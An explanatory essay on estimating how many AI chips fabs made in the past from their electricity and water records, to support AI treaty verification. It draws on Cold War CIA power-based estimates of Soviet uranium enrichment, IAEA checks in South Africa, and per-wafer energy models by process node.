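# Estimating Past Chip Production from Fab Electricity and Water Use

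## What a chip factory makes and what its meters record

Records of a chip factory's past electricity and water use can help estimate how many chips it probably made. Chip factories, known as fabs, run day and night and use a lot of both. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, repeats an estimate that a single large fab can take up to 38 million litres of water a day. Companies keep their fabs' production records private, but the electricity and water usually come through a utility's meter, and the utility keeps the readings, mostly for billing. Cold War analysts estimated uranium enrichment from power use in the same way. The people interested in doing this for chips are mainly those who study how governments might limit AI, and who would need to know how many AI chips already exist.

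### How a wafer becomes chips

A fab makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that measure 300 mm (12 inches) across in modern plants. Older plants use smaller discs, so the industry converts output into 12-inch equivalents by area. Machines build circuits on a blank wafer one patterned layer at a time, repeating much the same steps for each. One machine deposits a thin film. Another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist through a mask, which works as a stencil. Chemicals or plasma etch away the exposed film. The fab then strips off the leftover resist and rinses the wafer with ultrapure water, which it purifies on site because trace minerals would ruin the circuits.

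Each pass through lithography adds a mask layer. An advanced wafer has dozens of these layers, sometimes more than eighty, and goes through several hundred to over a thousand operations in all. The number of layers processed is a better measure of a fab's work than the number of wafers, because an 80-layer wafer needs roughly twice the processing of a 40-layer one. Layers also differ in electricity use, since the finest ones need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which draw far more power than older ones.

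An advanced chip commonly takes two to four months to make, and much of that time is spent waiting for the next machine. A wafer finished in March may have first used electricity in December. Each month's power bill therefore covers wafers at every stage of completion, and a fab that is taking on more work will use more electricity well before it ships more chips. The mismatch between electricity use and output mostly evens out over a full year, but it may not over a quarter.

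Engineers group manufacturing technologies into generations called process nodes, with names such as 7 nm or 3 nm. These names once referred to a physical dimension but are now just labels. A fab's utilisation is the share of its capacity that it uses. For example, a plant that can process 50,000 wafers a month but processes 40,000 has a utilisation of 80%.

A saw cuts the finished wafer into rectangles called dies. An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations used to train and run AI systems, and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known example. An accelerator's main die is made on the same kind of production line as the processors in phones and laptops. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chipmaking, makes most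 AI chips on versions of one five-nanometre node, which probably only two or three plants support. They add that some of the same processes are also used to make smartphone chips.

The main die is also only part of the finished product. An accelerator needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which other firms make in other fabs, and a packaging plant has to join the memory to the die. Meters at the logic fab, which makes the main die, record none of that work. They also don't separate electricity or water use by product. The electricity meter at the grid connection gives one total for every lithography machine, vacuum pump and air filter on the site, and a site may hold several fabs at different nodes. The incoming water meter also gives only a total.

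### Why a starting count matters

If governments agreed to limit AI chips, they would first have to find the ones already in use. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, gives each country 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters that have more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. Each country compiles its own register, so other governments would need an independent figure for the total to judge how much is missing.

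*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes a scheme for checking what chips are doing. It assumes that monitors have already located the vast majority of chips and leaves the question of coverage to other work. Running a finished AI model takes relatively few chips, so the checks would give high confidence only if they reached virtually every relevant cluster.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traces 15.7 million of them to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown holders. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper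 bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The bound depends on the accuracy of the total, since a 5% error in the 20.2 million would amount to another million chips.

The manufacturer is the obvious source for a better total, because fabs track their products closely. The blogger nacicankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that, under an industry standard, the fab burns an identifier into each die during testing. The identifier typically encodes the production lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer, and an inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip. The blogger infers that TSMC keeps a full archive of these identifiers, which is reasonable, but the company has not confirmed it.

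A record like that counts individual chips, so it is more precise than any utility bill. But the company whose output is in question also keeps the record. In August 2025 the Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of process secrets, and nacicankaya argues that insiders with such access could also alter production records. The proposed remedy is for TSMC to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the archive now, which it could do without revealing the entries. If anyone later changed an entry, the archive would no longer match the fingerprint.

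This would protect the archive from the day of publication onwards, but it would not show that the archive was complete on that day. The blogger considers the possibility that chips were left out from the start and finds it contrived. That seems fair for TSMC, which has foreign customers and many outside observers. It is less obviously fair for a state-backed fab in a country that expects to sign a treaty and would like to keep some chips in reserve. A fab can also refuse to hand anything over.

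Electricity and water records, by contrast, are coarse and don't measure chip output directly. But another organisation often holds them, and it collected them before anyone thought of using them to estimate chip production. They could be used to check a declared production figure, or to estimate production where no figure has been declared.

Nuclear arms control has relied on both kinds of evidence. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how countries declare their nuclear material and international inspectors check the accounts by taking measurements on site. The system at first concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, because centrifuges that enrich uranium scatter distinctive particles detectable at some distance. Baker thinks verified accounting could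 carry over to high-end chips, but finds no obvious equivalent of the particles. A fab's utility use is also a physical by-product of the work, but it is weaker evidence because a power reading cannot identify what was made, whereas particles can identify the material.

### What existing proposals ask of fabs

Since 2023, several researchers studying how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement have proposed putting inspectors inside fabs. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors could determine the number and type of chips a plant makes. They could infer what kinds of chip the plant can produce from the presence of EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Floor area or the number of lithography machines would bound how many chips it could make. Wasil and colleagues also raise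 the option of continuous monitoring by inspectors on site.

Other authors propose tracking each chip. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would track new AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until they are installed in a declared data centre, and would halt production where such tracking was not feasible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) backs a registry that runs from fabrication to destruction, and compares it to nuclear material accounting. According to the same paper, fewer than two dozen facilities made chips below 14 nm as of 2023, which makes a registry easier to enforce than it would be for a widely produced commodity. As a precedent for monitoring factories from outside, Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the perimeter of former missile plants and weigh, and sometimes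 x-ray, the larger vehicles leaving them.

These measures cover current and future production. An inspector who counts lithography machines in a fab in 2027 learns what the plant can make in 2027. If the owner added half of the machines in 2026, the count will badly overstate what the plant could have made in 2024. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose locating chips at an initial moment, through self-reporting and inspection or by monitoring fabs, and tracking them from then on. Fab monitoring covers only chips made after it begins, so finding older chips depends on declarations and inspections to check them.

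This literature does discuss power monitoring, but nearly always for data centres. Wasil and colleagues suggest using the energy that reaches a data centre to estimate how many calculations it performs, but concede that such a coarse measure may catch only large violations. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's energy consumption with its reported growth and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose placing sensors such as power meters inside data centres to check that the declared work adds up to what the chips must have done. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten survey include power monitoring, as a way to find hidden facilities. They mention fabs as a complication because fabs, like smelters and paper mills, draw a large, flat, continuous load, so a data centre's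 load can be mistaken for a fab's.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) comes closest to using a fab's own meters, in a single line that lists electricity monitoring as one way to confirm that a fab has shut down. It rates the technology for verifying a shutdown as highly ready, but that for inspecting working fabs as only medium. That ordering makes sense, since it is much easier to tell whether a plant is running than how much it made.

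The survey tables have no entry for utility readings at fabs. Three of the eight proposals include fab inspections and six include some tracking of chip production, but neither heading mentions electricity or water. Koopmanschap and Barten group similar measures (one source alone lists up to a hundred), so a passing mention could fall under a broader heading, and someone outside the AI-treaty literature may have tried the idea. Still, a worked-out proposal for estimating past chip output this way appears to be missing.

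### From a meter reading to a number of chips

The estimate itself takes two lines of arithmetic:

wafers = (metered use − fixed load) ÷ use per wafer

AI chips = wafers × share given to AI × chips per wafer

The fixed load is what the fab consumes whatever its output, and the variable load is what rises and falls with production. The first line works for electricity in kilowatt-hours or water in litres. It also works with mask layers in place of wafers, which is often better, if the analyst then divides by the number of layers per wafer.

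In a hypothetical example, a fab uses 100 million kWh in a month, of which 60 million is fixed load, and each wafer adds 800 kWh. Dividing the remaining 40 million kWh by 800 gives 50,000 wafers processed. If a fifth of them carry AI accelerators and each yields 60 working chips, the month's output is 600,000 accelerators.

The analyst may lack information about every term. Even metered use, which looks the most reliable, can be inaccurate, because a meter can cover several buildings and misses power that the site generates for itself. The fixed load is harder to know because few outsiders can see a fab's consumption at zero output, and the calculation magnifies errors in it. Putting it at 70 million kWh instead of 60 million, a 17% error, lowers the estimate by 25%, to 37,500 wafers. The larger the fixed share of electricity use, the more the error grows.

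Use per wafer depends on the node and the number of layers. Companies and researchers often report it as an average that spreads the fab's whole consumption, including the fixed load, over its wafers. An estimate that first subtracts the fixed load must instead divide by the variable use per wafer. In the example, the average is 2,000 kWh, and dividing by it after subtracting the fixed load removes that load twice, which gives 20,000 wafers instead of the true 50,000.

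The second line of the estimate doesn't come from meter readings. Power readings can't be used to tell what share of the wafers went to AI, and changing that share from a tenth to two-fifths raises the example from 300,000 accelerators to 1.2 million. The number of chips per wafer depends partly on die size. The main die of an H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so a little over 60 fit on a wafer, compared with about 600 for a phone processor of 100 square millimetres. It also depends on yield, the proportion of dies that work, which companies guard closely. Some newer accelerators use two large dies each, which halves the count.

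An analyst who knows very little about a fab can still calculate the most it could have made, given its meter readings, by choosing the value of each unknown that gives the highest output. With no fixed load and every wafer used for AI chips, the upper bound in the example is 125,000 wafers and 7.5 million accelerators, more than twelve times the estimate. The bound that Wasil and colleagues calculate from lithography machines would often be tighter if the number of machines the fab had at the time were known.

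## How power use served to estimate uranium enrichment

In the late 1950s the CIA wanted to know how much enriched uranium the Soviet Union was making. Its analysts could not get near the plants, but they could learn something about the power lines around them. They estimated a plant's output by dividing its electricity use by the electricity needed per unit of output. The fab estimate works the same way, but with far more unknowns than for the enrichment plants of that period.

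### Why gaseous diffusion suited the method

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Nuclear weapons generally use uranium enriched to around 90% uranium-235, while most power reactors use 3% to 5%. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them by weight, using uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas easily. Fluorine has only one stable isotope, so two molecules of the gas differ in weight only if their uranium atoms do (World Nuclear University lecture, 2025).

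In a gaseous diffusion plant, compressors push the gas against a porous barrier. Molecules containing uranium-235 are lighter and move slightly faster, so they get through slightly more often. A single pass raises the share of uranium-235 by less than half a percent of its starting value, so the plant repeats the step in a long chain of stages. The Portsmouth plant in Ohio had about 4,000 stages in three buildings with some 37 hectares of roof, according to *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001). Compressing the gas takes nearly all of a diffusion plant's electricity. Operators run the chain day and night because the enrichment builds up gradually along it and is lost if they stop.

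The separative work unit, or SWU, measures how much separation a plant has done:

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. Making a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium, with waste at 0.3%, takes about 218 kg of feed and 193 SWU.

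Bernstein puts the electricity use of gaseous diffusion at about 2,400 kWh per SWU, and the World Nuclear University lecture gives figures of up to 3,000. The estimate then takes one line:

SWU = metered electricity ÷ electricity per SWU

Unlike the fab formula, the enrichment formula doesn't need a fixed load, because nearly all of a diffusion plant's power goes to separation. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on the Soviet estimates at the CIA, wrote that output was "directly proportional" to power.

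Diffusion plants also make a single product if the analyst measures output in SWU, but the enrichment level of the uranium can vary. Portsmouth made uranium enriched to about 90% for the US government until November 1992, then switched to reactor fuel at 4% to 5%. A million SWU can yield about 5 tonnes of the 90% uranium or 160 tonnes of the reactor fuel, and either would take the same amount of electricity. Analysts studying the Soviet Union in the 1950s could mostly ignore this problem, because the country had few power reactors to supply.

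### Reading the Urals grid from a magazine

In August 1958 Charles Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from *Ogonëk*, a Soviet picture magazine. Reeves had once controlled power flows for the Boston Edison Company and now collected data on the electricity supply to Soviet atomic sites. The photograph showed the control room in Sverdlovsk from which dispatchers ran the Urals grid, with a large diagram of power stations, lines and substations on the wall. As Lowenhaupt writes in *The Decryption of a Picture*, censors had taped over the names and meters, and the photograph cut off the diagram's edges.

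Three atomic sites drew power from this grid: a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, a gaseous diffusion plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk, and a complex near Nizhnyaya Tura that the CIA had not identified. Reeves tried to estimate how much power could reach each one. A separate group of CIA economists instead estimated the region's total generation and subtracted ordinary consumption. Managers doubted that either method would produce a reliable figure.

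At first nobody could interpret the diagram. It might have covered only the Sverdlovsk area or most of the Urals, and its dots might have stood for generators, transformers or switches. If the dots at a substation were transformers, Reeves could count them to get a fairly close estimate of the power passing through it. If they were switches, he would have to estimate it from the transmission lines and the output of the power stations connected to them.

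He first identified the Kama hydroelectric station near Perm, which had an unusually long row of 24 small generators and a pattern of outgoing lines that he recognised from a drawing in a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications had also reported two 220-kilovolt lines from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so he could follow those lines across the diagram and identify what they reached. Two of the power stations he identified this way had eight dots and five dots, matching the numbers of generators that a British delegation had counted when it visited both in 1957.

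Reeves took three months to fill in the rest and two more to work out the implications. By his own count, he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four reports from visiting delegations, 11 accounts by returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. He also had some luck. He found another copy of the same picture, cropped a little higher, from which he could infer a 220-kilovolt substation at Verkh-Neyvinsk. The CIA recovered camera balloons that had drifted over the region, and their photographs showed the strips cleared through the forest for power lines. In late 1958 the Soviets published a book celebrating forty years of electric power in the Urals.

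The book gave the length of the first 220-kilovolt line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. He also found that other distances matched press reports of how many miles of line the Soviets had built each quarter or year. Another balloon photograph showed that the route bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. Reeves concluded that the large power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed only to supply the two atomic sites.

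In April 1959 he estimated the power supply to Verkh-Neyvinsk at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, about half of what the American diffusion plant at Oak Ridge used. He estimated 150 MW for Kyshtym, plus or minus 30%, and up to 100 MW for the unidentified complex. That July a U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh-Neyvinsk. The substations looked much as he had deduced, and study of the images suggested that his power estimate was about 10% too high.

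This was an impressive result from a censored photograph, but the U-2 images did not measure power directly. Analysts inferred it again from a better view of the equipment. The account also comes from the colleague who had pushed Reeves to attempt the estimate, and successes are more likely than failures to be written up. The method worked here, but one published case is not enough to tell how often it would.

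Analysts also had to be sure that the plant was using the power. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) listed an 800 MW power station, with another 200 MW under construction, as principally serving the Verkh-Neyvinsk plant. The center's analysts were also asked to look south of Sverdlovsk for new industry that might explain the large power capacity there. They found none, but cloud covered much of the region and could have hidden a factory.

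### From megawatts to enriched uranium

A plant that draws 1,000 MW for a whole year uses 8.76 billion kWh. At 2,400 kWh per SWU, that makes 3.65 million SWU, enough for about 19 tonnes of uranium at 90% enrichment. A less efficient plant would have made less with the same electricity:

| Average power | SWU a year at 2,400 kWh per SWU | SWU a year at 3,000 kWh per SWU |
|---|---|---|
| 850 MW (Reeves's lower limit) | 3.10 million | 2.48 million |
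| 909 MW (if his figure was 10% too high) | 3.32 million | 2.65 million |
| 1,000 MW (his estimate) | 3.65 million | 2.92 million |
| 1,150 MW (his upper limit) | 4.20 million | 3.36 million |

The highest figure in the table is 1.7 times the lowest. A 10% error in the power figure produces a 10% error in the estimated output. But in the fab estimate, subtracting the fixed load magnifies any percentage error.

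Both columns could be wrong for a Soviet plant of the 1950s. Lowenhaupt stresses in another article that Soviet engineers designed their plants from scratch, and early designs tend to be less efficient than later ones. At 4,000 kWh per SWU, Reeves's 1,000 MW would have produced only 2.19 million SWU. Reeves could narrow the uncertainty about power by finding more photographs and press reports, but these contained little about how well the barriers worked.

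Estimating a stockpile requires the plant's output for every year it ran, but the photograph showed the grid at only one moment. Reeves used the number of generators at one station to date the photograph to between mid-1957 and July 1958. Reconstructing the power supply to the Urals sites from 1947 to 1957 took another year of work with the economists.

Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods* describes the same problem at Tomsk in Siberia. A U-2 photographed a diffusion plant there in August 1957, with four working buildings and a fifth under construction. The plant was about a sixth the size of Oak Ridge, which drew about 2,000 MW, so it would have needed roughly 330 MW if its design was comparable. But analysts could not tell from the images how long each installation had been running. They got many of the dates the following spring from a defector who had served in a construction brigade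 at the site.

NonPro Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* summarises a US estimate that the Soviet Union had made the equivalent of 76,000 kg of weapon-grade uranium-235 by mid-1961 and would reach about 285,000 kg by mid-1966. At 193 SWU per kilogram, the first figure comes to about 14.7 million SWU, or four years' output from a plant like Verkh-Neyvinsk running at 1,000 MW. The forecast implies about 8 million SWU a year, which would require a steady 2,200 MW at diffusion plants. Both figures look plausible beside the power estimates, although such totals also depend on the assumed efficiency and running time of every plant.

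### What the power figures missed

US analysts learned about the power supply of Soviet enrichment plants faster than they learned about the plants themselves. *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, by the physicist Oleg Bukharin, traces this through declassified US estimates. In 1954, US intelligence complained that it had only meagre evidence about Soviet enrichment. By 1965, it had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the diffusion plants, based on overhead images and analysis of the grid, but its figures for the plants' efficiency and output were still very uncertain. Better figures would have required detailed knowledge of the technology inside the buildings, which images and grid analysis could not provide.

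The bigger mistake was about which technology was in use. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride in a cylinder at very high speed, so that the heavier molecules collect towards the wall. It needs no barriers and far less compression than a diffusion plant. In 2001, Bernstein estimated that a centrifuge plant used about a tenth of the electricity of a diffusion plant with the same capacity, which would be around 240 kWh per SWU, and had about a tenth of the roof area. The figure usually quoted for current centrifuges is around 50 kWh per SWU.

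American specialists knew that centrifuges were a realistic route to a bomb. In March 1964 Levin, Powers and Von Halle, who worked at Oak Ridge on the site of the American diffusion plant, tried in *Nth Power Evaluation* to relate a country's industrial capability to its chances of making a weapon with an open or secret centrifuge plant. Yet that July the US government judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, its joint assessment, that significant Soviet production by centrifuge was unlikely, citing the size of the Soviet diffusion complex.

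In fact, the Soviets had started a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 at Novouralsk, which the CIA knew as Verkh-Neyvinsk. They started the first part of a much larger plant there in 1962 and had completed the whole plant by 1964. The pilot plant was therefore already running when Reeves first looked at the photograph, at the same site whose power supply he later estimated well.

A good power estimate could easily miss centrifuges. The 15% margin on Reeves's figure was 150 MW, which at 240 kWh per SWU would run centrifuges producing about 5.5 million SWU a year, 1.5 times the output of the whole diffusion plant. The first Soviet machines may well have been less efficient, and the 1964 centrifuge plant was probably much smaller. Even so, centrifuges could add substantially to a site's output while changing its power use by no more than the error in the estimate.

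Converting a whole site would be even more misleading. If the Soviets had replaced all the diffusion equipment with centrifuges and kept output at 3.65 million SWU, power draw would have fallen from 1,000 MW to 100 MW. An analyst who still assumed diffusion would have concluded that the plant had cut production by 90%.

The Soviet authorities encouraged the mistake. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge project, went home and patented a design in the West. Soviet officials regarded the design as theirs but did not object, because a protest would have revealed their interest in centrifuges. The chief designer later wrote that giving up their claim was necessary to keep the technology hidden for over thirty years. Soviet planners also tried to limit physical traces. In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, argued for building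 the first plutonium plant beside a lake, partly because steam from cooling towers would have made a plant elsewhere easier to find.

A ceiling, the most a plant could have made with its electricity, fails in the same way if it assumes the wrong technology. To set a safe ceiling for Verkh-Neyvinsk, an analyst would have had to assume that centrifuges used all 1,000 MW. At 240 kWh per SWU, that gives 36.5 million SWU a year, ten times the diffusion figure. With today's machines it would be about 175 million. A ceiling that high would have been of little use in judging the Soviet stockpile.

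### Later uses in South Africa and China

South Africa is a closer precedent for estimating past production because inspectors had access to the enrichment plant's own records. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to judge whether the declaration was complete. The main difficulty was the Pilot Enrichment Plant, also called the Y Plant, which had made highly enriched uranium for weapons. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* describes its process as gas-nozzle technology, which South Africa called "unique in its concept". Outsiders therefore had no comparable plant to use as a reference for electricity use per SWU.

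South Africa first offered the plant's operating records, which the inspectors considered insufficient. It then added the material accounts and electricity consumption data, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). By South Africa's account, the plant began making highly enriched uranium in January 1978, stopped in August 1979 because of technical problems and restarted in July 1981. The electricity data went back only to 1980, so they missed the entire first production run of about 19 months.

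The inspectors also tried to balance the uranium-235 entering the plant against the uranium-235 leaving it, and found a discrepancy. The plant's managers had attached little value to the waste uranium and had never set up a formal programme to check their measurements of it. So the inspectors compared the other records, which covered electricity use, the times when each stage was available, operating conditions, and feed and product. These agreed with each other and with the declared production over the plant's fifteen years. The IAEA's report does not give an output figure derived from electricity use.

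In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview published by the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an inspector who worked on the enrichment side says he reconstructed the plant's operating history, estimated its losses and worked out how much it could reasonably have produced. He did this before he knew the figure South Africa had declared, so it could not have influenced his estimate. He also says the inspectors would have had no chance without help from the people who had run the plant.

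That help was necessary because the plant had worked badly. According to Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, South Africa designed it to make weapon-grade uranium, but because of operational problems it made less of that material than expected. The roughly 990 kg of highly enriched uranium it produced had an average enrichment of only 68%. An analyst who had only the power records and assumed that the plant worked as designed would probably have overstated what it made.

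The IAEA accepted the declaration in September 1993. Inspectors and South African staff then spent years measuring small quantities of uranium in thousands of waste drums, which added relatively little to the total.

China has never published its enrichment capacity, so outsiders have to estimate it. Hui Zhang, a researcher at Harvard, has done this repeatedly, and his revisions show how much the estimates can depend on dates. China made highly enriched uranium for weapons at two diffusion plants, Lanzhou and Heping. Zhang's *China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks* dated the start of the Heping plant to 1975, and a later paper of his changed this to 1970. Both papers date the end of its highly enriched uranium production to 1987, so the change lengthens its run from 12 years to 17. If the plant ran at a steady rate, this raises its estimated total output by about 40%.

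Yet *The History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in China* (Zhang, 2017) reworked the whole history using newly public information and arrived at a significantly smaller stock than most earlier independent estimates. Dates and other details of a plant's history evidently moved the total in both directions. Zhang attributes the revision to the new information and does not mention power data.

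Electricity would help even less with China's present plants, which use centrifuges. *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Zhang 2015) identified ten operating facilities at four sites from satellite images and open sources, and estimated their civilian capacity at about 4.5 million SWU a year, much more than earlier public estimates. It assigned one building of 9,450 square metres a capacity of 0.25 million SWU, or about 27 SWU per square metre. Diffusion plants with a total capacity of 4.5 million SWU a year would draw more than 1,200 MW, which would be hard to hide on any grid. Centrifuges would draw about 120 MW at Bernstein's rate and about 26 MW at the current rate, spread over several sites. An ordinary factory can use that much. *China's Uranium Enrichment* (Zhang 2025) still estimated each plant's capacity because China had released no official figures.

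### What a fab would need to have in common with a diffusion plant

The Urals estimate worked because the diffusion plant in effect made one product, used almost all its power to make it, and relied on a technology the analysts roughly understood. The estimate became uncertain where the analysts knew less about the technology, and it missed the centrifuges entirely because the technology had changed.

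Fabs make many kinds of chips, and the closest equivalent to the SWU is a count of mask layers, which measures work done whatever the chip. But analysts can't assume that most wafers on an advanced production line go to AI, whereas an analyst in 1958 could reasonably assume that most enriched uranium went to weapons. Portsmouth after 1992 is a better comparison for fabs than Verkh-Neyvinsk, because a power reading at Portsmouth could not have distinguished weapon material from reactor fuel.

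A commercial fab's technology is easier to identify than a Soviet enrichment plant's was. Fabs buy their most important machines from a small number of suppliers, and companies such as TSMC announce new nodes to attract customers. A new node also tends to need more electricity per wafer, so an analyst who missed the change would probably overestimate output. Missing the Soviet move to centrifuges led to underestimates, which were more dangerous because they hid production. A state-backed fab that kept its node and equipment secret would be closer to the Soviet case, though no change in chipmaking so far has come close to the centrifuge's tenfold cut in electricity per unit of output.

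The main weakness of applying this method to fabs is that a smaller share of their power use varies with production. A diffusion plant's compressors drive the separation, so when their power use falls, output usually falls too. Much of a fab's electricity keeps the air clean and the temperature steady, whether or not wafers are being processed. Analysts therefore have to estimate this fixed load separately, which the CIA never had to do for diffusion plants.

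## How much electricity one wafer takes

Processing a 300 mm wafer takes about 670 kWh of electricity at the 28 nm node and roughly 2,000 kWh at 5 nm or 3 nm, according to the most widely used models. Both figures are averages that include the fixed load, so an analyst should divide the full meter reading by them to estimate the number of wafers.

The figures for electricity use per wafer come from models because nobody outside a chip company can measure how much a single wafer takes. Any error in the figures causes an error in the estimate of chip output.

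### Where a fab's electricity goes

About half of a fab's electricity runs the process tools, the machines that work on the wafers. Many deposition and etching machines work in a vacuum, so they need pumps, which usually run around the clock.

The other half runs the systems that support the tools. Fans push air through filters day and night to keep dust off the wafers. Exhaust ducts carry away chemical fumes, so the fab must draw in the same volume of outside air and bring it to the right temperature and humidity. Nearly all the electricity the tools use turns into heat, which chillers remove with cold water. Other equipment purifies water, compresses air and burns or scrubs waste gases before releasing them.

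The split of electricity between tools and support systems has changed a little over time. TechInsights, a firm that analyses chips and fabs, has modelled it back to the 130 nm node. Its analyst Scotten Jones presented the model at a 2023 conference and summarised it on SemiWiki, an industry site. In the model, tools took about 43% of the electricity from 130 nm to 40 nm, in line with a study by the US industry consortium SEMATECH. Their share stayed between 40% and 50% until fabs began using EUV machines, then rose to between 50% and 55%.

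Other figures are close to these. Gallagher (2025), in *Enabling climate aware process development for IC chip manufacturing*, estimates that 40–50% of the electricity goes to uses other than the process tools, at nodes from 28 nm to the planned A14 generation. She works at imec, a Belgian research institute that runs its own pilot fab and develops chipmaking processes with manufacturers. The *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*, from the think tank interface, puts the tools at about 56% of all energy used in chipmaking. For TSMC's fabs, Chia-Wei Chao of the Taiwan Climate Action Network says the tools use roughly half and lighting about 2.5%, in Eco-Business' *TSMC's renewable energy gap is putting Taiwan's AI chip advantage at risk* (2026).

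Some of the variation probably comes from how each study divides equipment between tools and facility. The interface figure includes vacuum systems in the facility share. A study that grouped the pumps with the tools they serve would report a higher tool share for the same fab. None of these studies gives separate shares for chillers, clean-room air, water purification and exhaust treatment. For a wafer that takes 2,000 kWh, the support systems together use about 800 to 1,000 kWh.

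### Building the figure from individual steps

Modellers start with the list of steps a wafer goes through and add up the electricity for each one. Rolin (2022), in *The Environmental Footprint of Si Chip Manufacturing*, sets out the method that imec uses. For each step, it divides what the machine consumes by the number of wafers the machine processes in the same time:

electricity per wafer = sum over all steps of (tool power ÷ wafers per hour) + share of facility load

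In a hypothetical example, a machine draws 60 kW and processes 60 wafers an hour, so it uses 1 kWh per wafer. If each mask layer needs 15 such steps, the machines use 15 kWh per layer. The facility uses another 12 kWh per layer, which makes 27 kWh per layer and 2,160 kWh for a wafer with 80 layers.

The per-layer figures in the example are realistic. In *Economic and Embodied Energy Analysis of Integrated Circuit Manufacturing Processes*, Nagapurkar and Das of Oak Ridge National Laboratory assume 15 kWh per photomask for the process tools and 12.27 kWh for everything else, for several kinds of chip at around 20 nm. They drew these inputs from publications from 2015 and 2016.

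The power in the formula has to be the machine's average draw, since a machine rarely draws the maximum on its rating plate. In a 2020 article, imec describes multiplying each machine's measured average power by the time it spends on a wafer. imec used data from its own 300 mm fab and filled gaps with data from equipment suppliers.

The facility's share of the electricity is harder to assign to individual steps. Rolin's model estimates the electricity used for utilities such as cooling water and compressed air with SEMI S23, an industry standard for converting a tool's utility use into kilowatt-hours. For the building's infrastructure, the model divides the total electricity among the wafers.

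The electricity used per wafer depends on how many wafers the fab starts. In *Climate-aware semiconductor manufacturing and what that means to lithography*, Gallagher, Ragnarsson and Rolin (2024) assume a fab that starts 60,000 wafers a month. A real fab with a similar building that starts 30,000 a month would use more electricity per wafer than their model predicts.

A model built from individual steps can also leave things out. In *The need for bottom-up life-cycle assessment*, imec says that its models always miss some parts and that it looks to chipmakers, who see the total, to help correct them. *Imec makes virtual fab public for green analysis* (Edwards, 2023) reports that imec checks its data with partners including TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. But imec warns users of its public tool that the technologies in it do not represent any specific manufacturer's.

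### Estimates for each node

Of the easily found sources, Greenpeace's *Appendix A. Methodology* has the most complete figures by node. Alex de Vries wrote it to support a 2025 estimate of the electricity used to make AI chips. It gives the electricity used per square centimetre of wafer, including both tools and supporting equipment. The table multiplies this by 707 square centimetres, the area of a 300 mm wafer.

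| Node | kWh per cm² (Greenpeace) | kWh per wafer | Other estimates, kWh per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 0.943 | 670 | |
| 20 nm | 1.146 | 810 | 1,090–1,360 (Nagapurkar and Das, at 40–50 layers) |
| 14 nm | 1.134 | 800 | |
| 10 nm | 1.465 | 1,040 | |
| 7 nm (EUV) | 2.098 | 1,480 | |
| 5 nm | 2.871 | 2,030 | |
| 3 nm | 3.273 | 2,310 | about 2,000 (Gallagher and colleagues) |

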